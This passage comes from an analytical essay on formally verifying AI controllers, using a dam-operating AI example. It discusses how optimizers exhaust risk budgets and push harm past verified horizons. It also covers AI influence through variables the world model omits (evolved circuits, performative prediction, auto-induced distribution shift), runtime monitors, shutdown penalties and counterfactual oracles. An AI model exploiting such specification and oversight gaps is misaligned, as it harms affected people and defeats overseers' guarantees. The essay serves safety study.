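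CVaR also ignores harm outside the tail. If the worst 1 in 100 outcomes are floods, a schedule can put a little water in somebody's cellar on every ordinary day without changing the CVaR. Neither measure depends on whose property floods, and an optimizer will use up either allowance if causing harm increases revenue.

Some researchers have begun to account for the severity of violations in training and testing. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) compares a penalty based on how often an AI agent overspends with one that also depends on how much it overspends. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds profiles of how far a policy exceeds its limit.

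### How close trained controllers come to their limits

Many constrained learners maximize the reward minus λ times the cost. They raise the multiplier λ when the cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. When a policy is safely within its limit, λ can fall, which makes risk attractive again. The updates therefore push the cost toward the limit from both above and below.

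In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The robots incurred costs for things such as entering hazardous areas or speeding, and the average cost per episode was supposed to stay below 25. Five of the training methods generally kept costs near or below that limit. On the four tasks involving moving around an arena or reaching with an arm, 47 of these methods' 60 final averages were within two points of 25, some slightly over. On the four walking tasks, none of their 60 final averages was that close, and 57 were under the limit. A sixth method, PPOSauté, often behaved almost as if there were no limit, and its average cost on one task was 480.

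Costs on the walking tasks were low mainly for two reasons. In some tasks the limit was irrelevant, because even a robot trained without one kept its cost below 25. In others the robots had learned badly. On the hardest version of a task for a six-legged robot, for example, robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 1.4 and earned no reward. Tomilin and colleagues describe some of the policies as overly conservative, and found that a different training scheme made better use of the budget on one task.

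One of their tuning experiments shows that a gain in skill may bring little improvement in safety. On a task that involved pushing a block past hazards, changing one general training setting more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's reward, from 25.3 to 81.2, but left its safety cost almost unchanged, at 24.9 compared with 24.6 before.

Other experiments also ended near the limit. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), a learner trained under a tight, a medium and a loose budget finished within 2 per cent of the limit each time. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trained customer-service agents that could hand out vouchers, with a target rate of 20 per cent. The agents first learned to give out fewer, then gave out more until they hit the ceiling, and a sharp rise in the penalty forced the rate back down.

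Some learners went well past the limit. *Learning When to Act* (2026) allowed one learner violations 1 per cent of the time, but its final models averaged 43 per cent on a pendulum, with wide variation between runs, and 59 per cent on a simulated quadrotor. In *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026), only one of the methods compared had an average final cost within budget on every task. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) points out that even a learner that meets its limit on average may break it in many individual episodes. It also describes a case where the learned cost model fails to detect an unsafe action, and the penalty then grows without bound while the policy stays unsafe.

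None of these controllers had to pass a verifier. A verifier that required an average cost of at most 25 would reject the policies above that limit but accept one at 24.9, which would usually outscore a more cautious policy.

### When spending the budget is reasonable

A defender of risk budgets can reply that they are meant to be used in full. If the people below the dam have accepted a flood risk of 1 in 1,000 in return for cheap electricity, a schedule that uses only half of that risk forgoes electricity they wanted. On this view, anyone who thinks the full budget is too dangerous should have asked for a smaller one.

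This is right if the limit reflects what the risk is worth, but people often set limits because they can't agree on how to value harm. In the earlier example, the controller gained 0.01 by accepting a risk of 10⁻⁴, which is worthwhile only if the harm is valued at less than 100. If it is valued at 1,000, the mixed policy is worth 10.01 − 0.1 = 9.91, less than the safe policy's 10. ARIA's 2024 plan included a further decision before each deployment, to ensure that expected benefits exceed risks. The mixed policy would easily pass that test, because 9.91 is far above zero. To notice that the safe policy is better, the reviewers would have to check how much benefit the last part of the risk added. The multiplier measures this, here 100 per unit of probability, and they can compare it with their estimate of the harm.

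The reply also assumes that the modelled risk is the real one. Suppose a planner sets the dam's margin so that a normally distributed error causes a flood with probability 10⁻⁴, but the true standard deviation is 20 per cent larger than the model's. The real probability is then almost 10⁻³, about ten times the limit. With the same underestimate, a schedule with a modelled risk of 10⁻⁶ would have a real risk of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, which is still within the limit. Risk allocation can add an optimizer's curse, because it moves risk to wherever the model shows the least added risk for a given gain.

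*Distributionally Robust Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2022) allocates risk against a set of possible distributions, which keeps the real risk within the budget if the set includes the true one. The case for letting an optimizer spend its whole budget is strongest when the model is conservative in this way, the limit is based on the severity of the harm, and the operators issue the budget only once, because risk accumulates when the budget renews with every schedule.

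## Harm after the verified horizon and across many compliant steps

An AI that runs a dam and gets a new safety certificate every month can cause harm that none of the certificates covers. *Delayed harm* occurs after the period a guarantee covers. To prevent it, engineers need a condition on the state in which a schedule ends. *Accumulated harm* builds up over many steps that each comply, so preventing it requires a record of what earlier schedules and other systems have already done.

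### Why an optimizer moves costs past the deadline

The dam's AI maximizes revenue over 30 days, so nothing that happens after day 30 affects its score. It will choose an action that earns £1 more by day 30 even if that action costs £1 million afterwards.

How much water the AI leaves in the reservoir at midnight on day 30 depends on the weather. After a dry month, the turbines have spare capacity and any water left in the reservoir has earned nothing, so the AI runs the reservoir down and may leave the town short of water. After a wet month, the turbines are already at full capacity, and the only way to lower the reservoir is to open the gates. Water released through the gates earns nothing, and a lower reservoir yields less energy, so the AI leaves it full.

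Suppose the reservoir must stay at or below 100 metres, and the river can carry 1,000 cubic metres per second before it floods the town. The worst storm in the world model brings in 1,500 cubic metres per second for a day. The dam then has to store the other 500, or 43 million cubic metres over the day. If each metre of the reservoir holds 20 million, the level rises by 2.16 metres. A reservoir at 99.5 metres on the evening of day 30 breaks no limit, but if that storm is about to arrive, every setting of the gates will either push the reservoir over its limit or flood the town.

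For most of the month, the flood limit makes the AI keep room for storms. Near the end it no longer does, because the water from a storm that starts late on day 30 reaches the town on day 31. Keeping 2.16 metres free on the last day would cost only about £5,000, since each metre of height is worth 2 per cent of revenue. But the AI gains nothing from this within the 30 days, so it lets the reservoir fill.

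### States with no safe continuation

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) illustrates the same problem with a robot driving towards a wall. A robot with speed *v* and maximum deceleration *u* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*u*) to stop, which is 10 metres at a speed of 10 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s². If the robot is only 8 metres from the wall, it has not collided yet but can no longer avoid doing so. Even under full braking it hits the wall after 1.1 seconds, so a safety proof that covered only the next second would still hold.

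A system that meets every limit now may therefore be unable to meet them later, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) stresses. To stay safe forever, a system must stay in a *controlled-invariant* set, where every state has some permitted action that keeps the system in the set. The largest such set within the limits contains every state from which the system can stay safe forever. For the robot, these are the states in which it has room to brake.

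If storms arrive without warning, the dam's reservoir has to be at 97.84 metres or lower when one begins. If forecasters can give a day's reliable warning, 99.5 metres is safe, because the operators can lower the reservoir by almost 4 metres before the storm. Engineers need to know how large storms get and how much warning there will be, because they can't work out the safe levels from the 30 days alone.

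### Inductive invariants

One way to cover the whole future is to prove that a single step never leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. *Sockeye* (2025), which describes a tool for checking hardware configurations, points out that testing any number of steps gives a guarantee only for that many. A proof by induction covers unlimited steps with three checks:

1. The system starts in a state with some property *I*.
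2. From any state with property *I*, every possible next state also has it.
3. Every state with property *I* meets the safety requirement.

A property that passes the first two checks is an *inductive invariant*. The safety requirement itself often fails the second check. "The town is dry" is true with the reservoir at 99.5 metres but may be false a day later. *CIll* (2026), a paper on generating invariants with language models, calls such a case a *counterexample to induction*. If the system can reach that starting state, the requirement can fail and the design needs to change. If it can't, engineers can strengthen the property to exclude the state. They can also use *k-induction*, which assumes the property has held for the last *k* steps instead of just one.

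A stronger property for the dam is that the reservoir always has room for whatever the worst storm could still add. During a storm, the free space shrinks, but so does the amount of rain still to come. Afterwards the reservoir may be full, and with an ordinary inflow of 100 cubic metres per second the operators need about 13 hours to make room again. The proof must therefore assume a minimum gap between storms as well as a maximum storm size. These bounds must hold on every future day, and the gates must keep working, but the proof doesn't need daily forecasts. If the climate produces storms above the assumed maximum in twenty years, the proof will no longer apply to the real river.

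Sometimes no such bounds exist. According to *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026), certain random processes can have a positive chance of staying safe forever only if there is a set of safe states that they almost surely never leave once inside. If the dam is modeled as such a process, and the model gives even impossibly large storms a tiny probability, no such set exists. The dam will then almost certainly flood the town some day, and a specification can limit only how likely that is within a given time.

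### Terminal sets and recursive feasibility

Many industrial controllers use *model predictive control*. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again. Its actions can lead to a state from which no plan meets the limits. A controller is *recursively feasible* if having a valid plan now guarantees that it will have one at the next step, and so at every later step.

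The standard way to ensure this is to require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a controlled-invariant set inside the limits. Derajić explains why this works. Suppose today's 30-day plan ends in the terminal set. Tomorrow, the controller can drop the first day, keep the other 29 and add one more day that stays in the terminal set. This plan is valid, so tomorrow's search will have at least one valid option, although it may find a better one. The same argument applies every day after that.

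For the dam, the terminal set could be all levels up to 97.84 metres, with no storm under way. The AI would still maximize 30 days of revenue, but it would have to leave room for a storm on day 31, which would reduce that revenue by about £5,000. This takes little computation because the planner doesn't have to simulate the following years. The terminal set summarizes them, using the same bounds on storms as the invariant and a rule for operating the gates that keeps the reservoir inside the set. Since the AI will probably finish at exactly 97.84 metres, the engineers should add a margin for model error.

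A long enough planning horizon also ensures recursive feasibility without a terminal set, but *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that engineers generally can't know how long it must be. Engineers can instead make every plan end at rest, which requires little knowledge of the future but can drastically shrink the set of states from which the controller can operate. For example, a robot that must be able to stop within two seconds can't drive very fast.

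*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews a way to enlarge a small terminal set. Engineers write a fixed backup policy, such as braking hard, and add every state from which that policy reaches the small set within the allotted time without breaking a limit. The enlarged set is also controlled invariant, and it grows when the backup policy is allowed more time. The model then has to predict only the backup manoeuvre and what happens inside the small set.

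These guarantees are easy to lose in practice. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) points out that a numerically approximated terminal set is generally not invariant. Engineers also often let the plan miss the set, subject to a large penalty, so that the controller always has a plan to carry out. But the plan may then lead out of the safe region, and an optimizer will miss the set whenever doing so improves its objective by more than the penalty.

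Changing limits cause a different problem, because a plan made under the old limits may not end in the new terminal set. Suppose the town builds houses closer to the river, which lowers the safe flow from 1,000 to 900 cubic metres per second. The reservoir now needs 2.59 metres of free space instead of 2.16, so a plan that ends at 97.84 metres is no longer safe.

### How small risks compound

Terminal sets prevent a schedule from ending in a dangerous state, but a small risk in each period can still add up to a large one. If each of 10,000 independent steps has a 10⁻⁴ risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. For 1,000 deployments with the same risk each, it is about 9.5 per cent. The dam's limit of 1 in 1,000 per month permits a 45 per cent chance of at least one flood in 50 years.

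A similar bound can hold even if the steps aren't independent. If the verifier proves that each step's risk is at most *p* whatever happened before, the chance of completing *n* steps without a violation is at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it limits only each step's average risk over all possible histories, the total risk could be as high as *np*. With 10,000 steps and *p* = 10⁻⁴, a violation could therefore be certain.

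*Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (2021) describes the same problem in controllers that check only the next instant. When random disturbances have no maximum size, the system always has some chance of leaving the safe set, and this risk can accumulate over time until the probability of long-term safety is low.

Errors in the world model compound too, hence the (1 − ε)ⁿ rule from Dalrymple and colleagues, where ε limits the chance of a model error at each step. The proof applies to the real world if the model is right at every step. The chance of this is at least 1 − ε for the first step, and each further step multiplies it by at least 1 − ε, provided that ε also limits the chance of an error after a run of correct steps. With hourly steps, the formula gives:

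| Length of operation | Guaranteed chance of compliance, ε = 10⁻⁴ | Guaranteed chance of compliance, ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.8% | 99.998% |
| 30 days | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 year | 41.6% | 99.1% |
| 10 years | 0.02% | 91.6% |

An inductive invariant proves safety for all time relative to the model, but for any fixed ε > 0 the real-world guarantee still shrinks towards zero as *n* grows.

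The formula gives only a minimum chance of compliance, however, and the real chance may be much higher. It treats every model error as a violation, although many are harmless. Errors also tend to persist. If the rainfall model is wrong, it was probably wrong from the start, so running the dam for another month adds less risk than the formula implies. The formula is most useful for showing how accurate a model must be to support a long guarantee. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance of compliance over ten years, ε would have to be about 1 in 9 million per hour.

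### Compliant steps that add up to harm

Harm can accumulate without any element of chance. Suppose the dam's specification lets each day's releases wear away at most 1 millimetre of the river bank, and a house stands 3 metres from the edge. The AI uses the full allowance because larger bursts earn more. After 3,000 days, or just over eight years, the edge reaches the house, even though the model predicted the erosion correctly and every schedule complied with the specification.

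The engineers' mistake was limiting the daily change but not the total. A rule keeping the bank at least 2 metres from the house would have stopped the erosion after 1,000 days. An invariant or terminal set could enforce that rule, as long as the model tracked the bank's position from one schedule to the next.

A harmful task can also consist of parts that are harmless on their own. Suppose one AI plans to have the reservoir at 97.8 metres on Friday. A second schedules maintenance that takes half the gates out of service for the weekend. A third releases water that weekend from a dam on a tributary. Each plan passes verification because its model assumes ordinary conditions everywhere else, but together they could flood the town in a storm. This could happen by accident, or someone could deliberately request all three plans.

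A verifier with access to all three plans could find the conflict. A harmful task split into pieces of information would be harder to detect, because a person can collect the pieces from different systems and combine them somewhere else. To rule this out, the verifier would have to predict what people will do with each answer and estimate what they already know.

### Short deployments and deadlines

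Dalrymple and colleagues propose limited deployments partly because a shorter horizon makes verification easier. As Kolly and Segerie describe Dalrymple's plan, a top-level policy might run for a week and each narrow agent under it for a minute. If people are not satisfied with the result, they can start again. Regular reviews also let engineers correct the world model before its errors compound for years.

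To make the agents stop on time, the designers would make their rewards negative after the deadline unless they have shut down. Suppose the dam can earn at most £3.5 million in a month, and the AI is penalised £350 million if it is still running afterwards. If a policy leaves the AI running in more than 1 per cent of cases, its expected penalty is above £3.5 million, so its expected score is below zero. If some other policy always shuts the AI down and never scores below zero, the best policy must shut it down at least 99 per cent of the time.

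An AI with this reward has less reason to keep control of the dam after the deadline, but also no reason to leave the dam in a safe state. Other parties with longer aims can exploit this. For example, an electricity trader could pay the AI extra this month for a contract that forces the dam to run dangerously full next month. If the AI can sign contracts or start other programs, its actions can continue to have effects after it stops running.

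Shorter deployments can also increase the total risk if the risk budget for each one stays the same. Twelve monthly deployments, each with a flood risk of 1 in 1,000, give a total risk of about 1.2 per cent a year. With the same budget for each of 365 daily deployments, the total is about 31 per cent. Keeping the total at 1.2 per cent would require a daily budget of about 1 in 30,000.

Re-verification can miss harm that an earlier deployment set up. ARIA's sample specification compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. If the reservoir is full and a storm is arriving on day 31, the town may flood even if the AI does nothing, so the flood doesn't count against the new schedule. The guarantee for the old schedule ended at midnight. The engineers could compare the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had never run the dam, but that becomes harder to model every month.

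Short deployments are safer when each must end in a terminal set, because the specification can then still protect the town on day 31 even if the objective stops at 30 days. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a trustworthy backup system, because some systems, such as a moving car, are not safe to switch off. The terminal set should then contain only states the backup system can handle.

### Budgets that carry over

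A cumulative budget limits the total harm or risk over many deployments. Schoellig and colleagues describe a version that limits the expected total cost over an unlimited future. A dam with the same flood risk every year can't meet such a limit, because its total risk grows without bound. It could comply if its risk fell fast enough, for example by starting at 1 in 2,000 and halving every year. The total would never exceed 1 in 1,000, but by the tenth year the yearly risk could be only about 1 in a million. A less demanding budget might cover 50 years and then require a public decision on whether to renew it.

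The verifier needs to track how much of a cumulative budget is left. Engineers can add the remaining amount to the state in the world model, so that each schedule starts with what the previous ones left. The record has to survive software updates and changes of operator, or the AI will get a fresh budget each time. If several dams affect the same town, they also need a shared record and a rule for dividing the budget, since otherwise one dam could use it all. An optimizer will still tend to use whatever it receives, but the total is fixed.

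A cumulative budget can limit millimetres of erosion or the probability of floods, but for some harms nobody knows what to measure. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a human intervenes, because regulators can observe an agent's actions but not everything that might lead to a global catastrophe. Osogami argues that a sequence of individually acceptable actions can gradually make the world unsafe, and that existing limits on the computing power used for training don't account for abilities that come from reasoning during use.

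In the simplest version, an agent may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, a proposed limit and evidence from shorter sequences. They could leave out actions with negligible outside effects, such as producing a single word while reasoning.

Osogami concedes that length is "not a direct proxy for risk" but argues that longer sequences allow more outcomes, including more dangerous ones. That is true, but length is a crude measure. An agent could search the web a thousand times without hurting anyone, or flood a town with a single command to open its floodgates. It could also put hundreds of operations into one program and run it as a single action.

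The step from *T* − 1 to *T* is also weaker than a proof by induction, because it assumes without proof that one more action adds little risk. In the erosion example, a regulator who had seen 2,999 days without damage to the house would have approved day 3,000. Restarting the count after a human review can also hide the problem, because Osogami's rule considers only starting states that people would normally encounter without the agent, and a river bank that the agent has worn away for years may no longer be one of them.

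Osogami proposes limiting the total size of an *action graph* for several agents working together. The graph records how one agent's results feed into another's actions. A central controller could keep this record, or the agents could report their actions to each other. Osogami has no solution for agents that contribute to the same outcome by chance, as the three systems on the river might.

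## Influence through variables the world model omits

Terminal sets and cumulative budgets protect only against changes that the world model represents. An AI's output can also affect the world through a variable the engineers left out, as when the dam's schedule weakened the embankment. Human behavior is harder to account for than the condition of an embankment, because people notice what a system does and adjust to it.

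Suppose the fields between the dam and the town used to flood every second spring, so nobody lived there. The AI now stores the spring water to generate electricity for sale, and the fields flood about once in 20 years. Farmers notice the steadier river, plough the fields and build houses on them. Once 200 people live there, an average of ten people a year lose their homes to the river, up from none, although floods have become ten times rarer. Geographers call this the levee effect, and Gilbert White described it on American rivers in the 1940s.

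### Two paths around the proof

The dam's output now has three causal paths to harm:

- schedule → river level → water in the town
- schedule → steadier river → farms on the floodplain → flooded farmhouses
- schedule → steadier river → farms on the floodplain → banks around the fields → higher river at the town

The proof covers only the first path. On the second, the world model *M* can predict the river correctly every hour while the harm grows, because *M* has no variable for where people live.

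In the third path, effects on omitted variables go on to change the modelled ones, which makes the predictions wrong. A short release of 950 cubic metres per second used to spread over the fields and reach the town at 5.8 metres. The farmers have since built banks to protect their crops, so the water stays in the channel and reaches the town at 6.2 metres, above the 6-metre mark at which the town floods.

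Let *z* stand for the state of the omitted variable, here whether the fields have banks. The true probability of a flood under schedule *a* is:

P(flood | *a*) = Σ P(*z* | *a*) × P(flood | *a*, *z*), summed over every *z*

The engineers fitted *M* to records from years without banks, so it gives the flood probability only for that case. This equals the true probability if the schedule has no effect on the banks, or if the banks have no effect on floods. Otherwise it can be far off. If the probability is 1 in 1,000 without banks and 1 in 50 with them, and the schedule gives a 30 per cent chance that farmers build them, the true figure is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.0067, almost seven times the verified bound.

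Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar problem with road tests. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but the result may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A proof that models drivers as they behaved before the cars arrived would have the same weakness.

### Side effects and selected influence

The dam's AI attracted the farmers only as a side effect of storing water. It calculates revenue inside *M*, where the floodplain is empty, so a schedule gains no score by bringing people there. An optimizer that works only inside a model can exploit the model's errors, for instance by picking schedules whose danger the model underestimates, but it gets no score for effects that the model omits.

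Variables that the world model omits can influence which controller is chosen when the choice depends on real results. Suppose a company runs 20 certified controllers at 20 similar dams for five years and then installs the highest earner everywhere. Farmers use electric pumps in the evening, which raises the price the dams receive. The controllers that keep their rivers steadiest attract the most farmers to the floodplain, so they tend to earn the most. The company's selection method therefore favours controllers that encourage settlement on the floodplain, although no controller represents farmers and every certificate is still valid relative to *M*.

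Training an AI on real revenue could have the same effect, and so could an engineer who tries several versions and keeps the best. But the trial must last long enough for the influence to raise revenue. After one month, no farmer would have moved, so attracting farmers could not improve a controller's results.

Two experiments with evolved electronics show how selecting designs by their real results can find such paths. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could distinguish 1-kilohertz and 10-kilohertz tones. He used a chip that software can rewire and limited the circuit to 100 logic cells, with no clock. A genetic algorithm loaded each design onto the real chip, scored how well its output separated the tones, and bred new designs from the best.

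After several thousand generations, the circuit worked. Thompson then found that its performance fell when he held certain cells at constant values, even though those cells had no wired path to the output. They presumably affected the other cells physically, for example through electromagnetic coupling or the shared power supply. The circuit also worked less well when he moved it to a different part of the same chip. Designers usually model these chips as arrays of on-off switches, and in such a model the isolated cells could not affect the output. If Thompson had tested his candidates in a simulator of ideal switches, none would have scored higher for using those cells.

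In *The Evolved Radio* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell describe an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. One high-scoring circuit instead used tracks on the circuit board as an antenna and amplified radio waves from nearby computers. The score measured only the output, so amplifying an outside signal could score as well as generating one.

### Predictions that change what they predict

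A system that only makes forecasts can also influence the world. If residents respond to a flood warning by stacking sandbags, their houses may stay dry and the warning will look wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of such effects. Write θ for a forecasting model's settings and *D*(θ) for the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to its forecasts. The model's real average error is:

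error(θ) = E[ loss(θ, outcome) ], with the outcome drawn from *D*(θ)

Because θ appears in both places, the forecasts can lower the error either by matching people's behaviour better or by making people behave more predictably. A developer who repeatedly retrains the model on the latest data uses only the first method, since each round treats the data as fixed. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this retraining converges if people react weakly enough and the loss meets certain conditions. But a developer who tries many models on the public and keeps the one with the lowest real error also selects for models that make people more predictable.

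*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) tested whether learners can acquire this kind of influence by accident. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in the data it later receives. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike built a simple game in which giving up some reward now improved conditions at the next step. Training rewarded only the current step, so the learners should never have made that sacrifice. Some began to make it when the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced weaker learners with copies of stronger ones. Moving learners between environments, so that they did not benefit from their own earlier influence, reduced the effect.

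### The dispute over adequate world models

Andrew Dickson argues that the most worrying AI threats involve too much of the world for anyone to model. To prove that a chatbot's answer won't spread misinformation, engineers would have to know where the user will post it and who will read it. It isn't even clear which people's minds they would need to model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework has only moved the problem of safety "around a bit", because someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds values formal verification as one tool among several, but would rather see engineers list the dangers directly and ask why each one would or wouldn't occur. The talk also criticizes a proposal for machines that make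 only provably safe DNA. Scientists recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into rectangles. A world model built before that discovery could not have included this RNA, and scientists still have little idea what it does.

Defenders of the framework say that a cruder model would be enough for viruses. To show that a virus can't infect people, engineers could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a whole body. However, it would miss a route Dickson mentioned, in which someone uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

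Human behaviour is harder to bound. One critic asked how anybody could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the model should list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without saying how likely they are, and that the verifier should check the specification against all of them. The dam's engineers could let electricity demand take any value from zero to the capacity of the power lines, which is a sound bound that requires no psychology. It doesn't help with the farmers, because a model that represents people only as electricity customers has no variable for where they live. And if the engineers allowed everything people might do, no schedule would pass, because the possible behaviours would include blowing up the dam.

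Another of their replies, explicit uncertainty about the model, works better for the farmers' banks. Suppose the engineers assume, out of general caution, that the river at the town could be half a metre higher than predicted. The banks raise it by 0.4 metres, so the margin covers the rise even though nobody considered the farmers. A margin on a modelled variable protects against any omitted cause whose effect on that variable stays within the margin. But engineers can only guess how large a margin they need for causes they haven't considered, and no margin on the town's river level protects people in the farmhouses.

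The defenders' runtime monitor, which switches to a backup controller when the river departs from the model's predictions, would detect the effect of the banks too late. The banks make no difference until the river is high enough to reach the fields, which now happens about once in 20 years. Small floods would have exposed the model's error, but the AI prevents them. The first warning would come during a large flood, perhaps hours before the water reached the town. If the engineers had used the old river records to design the backup controller, its safe limits would be wrong too.

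Hatfield-Dodds calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, since the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor tests whether the model is accurate. Engineers can also monitor variables the model omits. For example, yearly aerial photographs of the valley would show the new houses, though someone would have to realise that the houses mattered to the dam.

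A world model makes explicit only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, which limits the reply that every safety method rests on assumptions and a world model at least states them. Nobody wrote down "no one will move to the floodplain", so an inspector would have to notice that it was missing. Real-world trials have an advantage here because they include variables that nobody listed, but they show only the effects that appear during the trial, and farmers take years to move.

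Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is persuasive for deliberate plans but doesn't cover unplanned effects. The evolved radio exploited signals in the room without modeling them, and the dam's AI attracted farmers without planning to.

Some defenders consider the approach suitable for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates argue the approach is feasible within this narrow scope but important across a much wider one, though different advocates often make the two arguments. A system can also move outside the narrow scope during use. The dam, for example, seems well understood until its effect on where people live starts to matter.

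*Provably Safe AI*, a summary of a July 2024 discussion between Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro, proposes a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt this or that the attempt would fail. Goldhaber, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wanted to take the bet, and the two settled most of the terms. Hatfield-Dodds wins if fewer than three copies of a lock with a verified design exist by the end of 2026, or if someone picks the lock by the end of 2027.

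Another commenter first wanted a definition of lock picking, and asked about a robot arm that takes the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. A mechanical model of the lock would not include the pocket. Omohundro similarly pointed out that standard models of steel beams fail if an adversary has tampered with the beams' manufacture. He concluded that formal models must also cover weaknesses in their own assumptions.

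### Removing the reward for influence

Engineers who can't list every variable can still try to ensure that a system gains nothing by using the unlisted ones. Armstrong and O'Rorke, in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2018), describe a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that answers questions under an unusual scoring rule. Before anyone reads an answer, a random device destroys it with a probability of, say, 1 per cent. If the device destroys the answer, people wait for the real outcome and an automatic system scores the answer against it. If the answer survives, people read it and the oracle receives a score of zero. Its expected score is therefore:

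0.01 × E[ score(answer, outcome) | nobody reads the answer ]

The oracle's answer can't influence the outcome in the only cases that are scored, so the oracle does best by forecasting honestly. The forecast describes a world in which nobody saw it. That suits a flood warning, because residents want to know how high the water will get if they do nothing. It is less useful for predicting a market price that will change when traders read the forecast.

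The scheme also requires that a destroyed answer have no effects. If people can infer the answer from the computer's power use, the answer may influence the outcome through another omitted variable, even in the scored cases. The oracle must also maximize only its score on the current question. Otherwise, it could use the answers people do read to make later events easier to predict.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to training. Its Predictor learns from a fixed dataset to estimate how likely statements are to be true. The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining a broad prior with that dataset. The dataset records most text as evidence that somebody made a claim, not that the claim is true. This should lead the Predictor to explain what people write instead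 of imitating them.

No part of training may reward, penalise or rank a version of the Predictor based on what happens after people use its answers. This rule also covers choosing which saved version to release. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but the current run never receives them.

The Predictor can still forecast its own effects. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, which can change the future but not the past. The software around it looks for a probability *q* that remains correct after its release:

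*q* = Q(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate that *y* is true given *x*, and "do" marks the intervention. Several values of *q* may work, or none. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the predictor releases a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 for an upward move, the number moves up with exactly that probability. Any forecast in this range would therefore be accurate, so a perfectly accurate predictor could still steer the number by choosing which forecast to release.

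They address this with a property called *consequence-invariance*. A predictor has this property if it gives the same probability to a question and to its relabelled version, where the relabelling rearranges possible futures but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails on a future coin toss is one example. The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant because it depends only on the prior and the data, and the relabelling changes neither.

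In the example, swapping up and down is such a relabelling. The predictor must therefore give the same probability to an upward move from +3 as to a downward move from −3, and at zero it must give each direction a probability of 1/2. Consequence-invariance rules out steering the number to +10 from every side, because that would require favouring upward moves at zero. It still allows steering towards zero, because pushing the number back from both sides is symmetrical. How much the property protects depends on how many suitable symmetries the world has, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse this. They also acknowledge that it would be hard to test from the outside whether training has the property.

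Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor anyway. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training error. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let *C* be the most that training can multiply this fraction within a band. At every stage of training:

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

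The bound holds because the dangerous fraction is at most *C* × *R* within every band, and therefore also on average over all bands. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If *R* is 1 in 1,000 with the same *C*, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

Nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies and must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause serious harm. If 1 per cent of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This estimate depends on independence, although the theorem does not. If a single misconception about depression caused all the errors,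 as many as 1 per cent of predictors could make every one.

The argument for a small *C* is that training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. This is plausible, but it is an assumption of the theorem, not a result. Testers could refute a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the claim.

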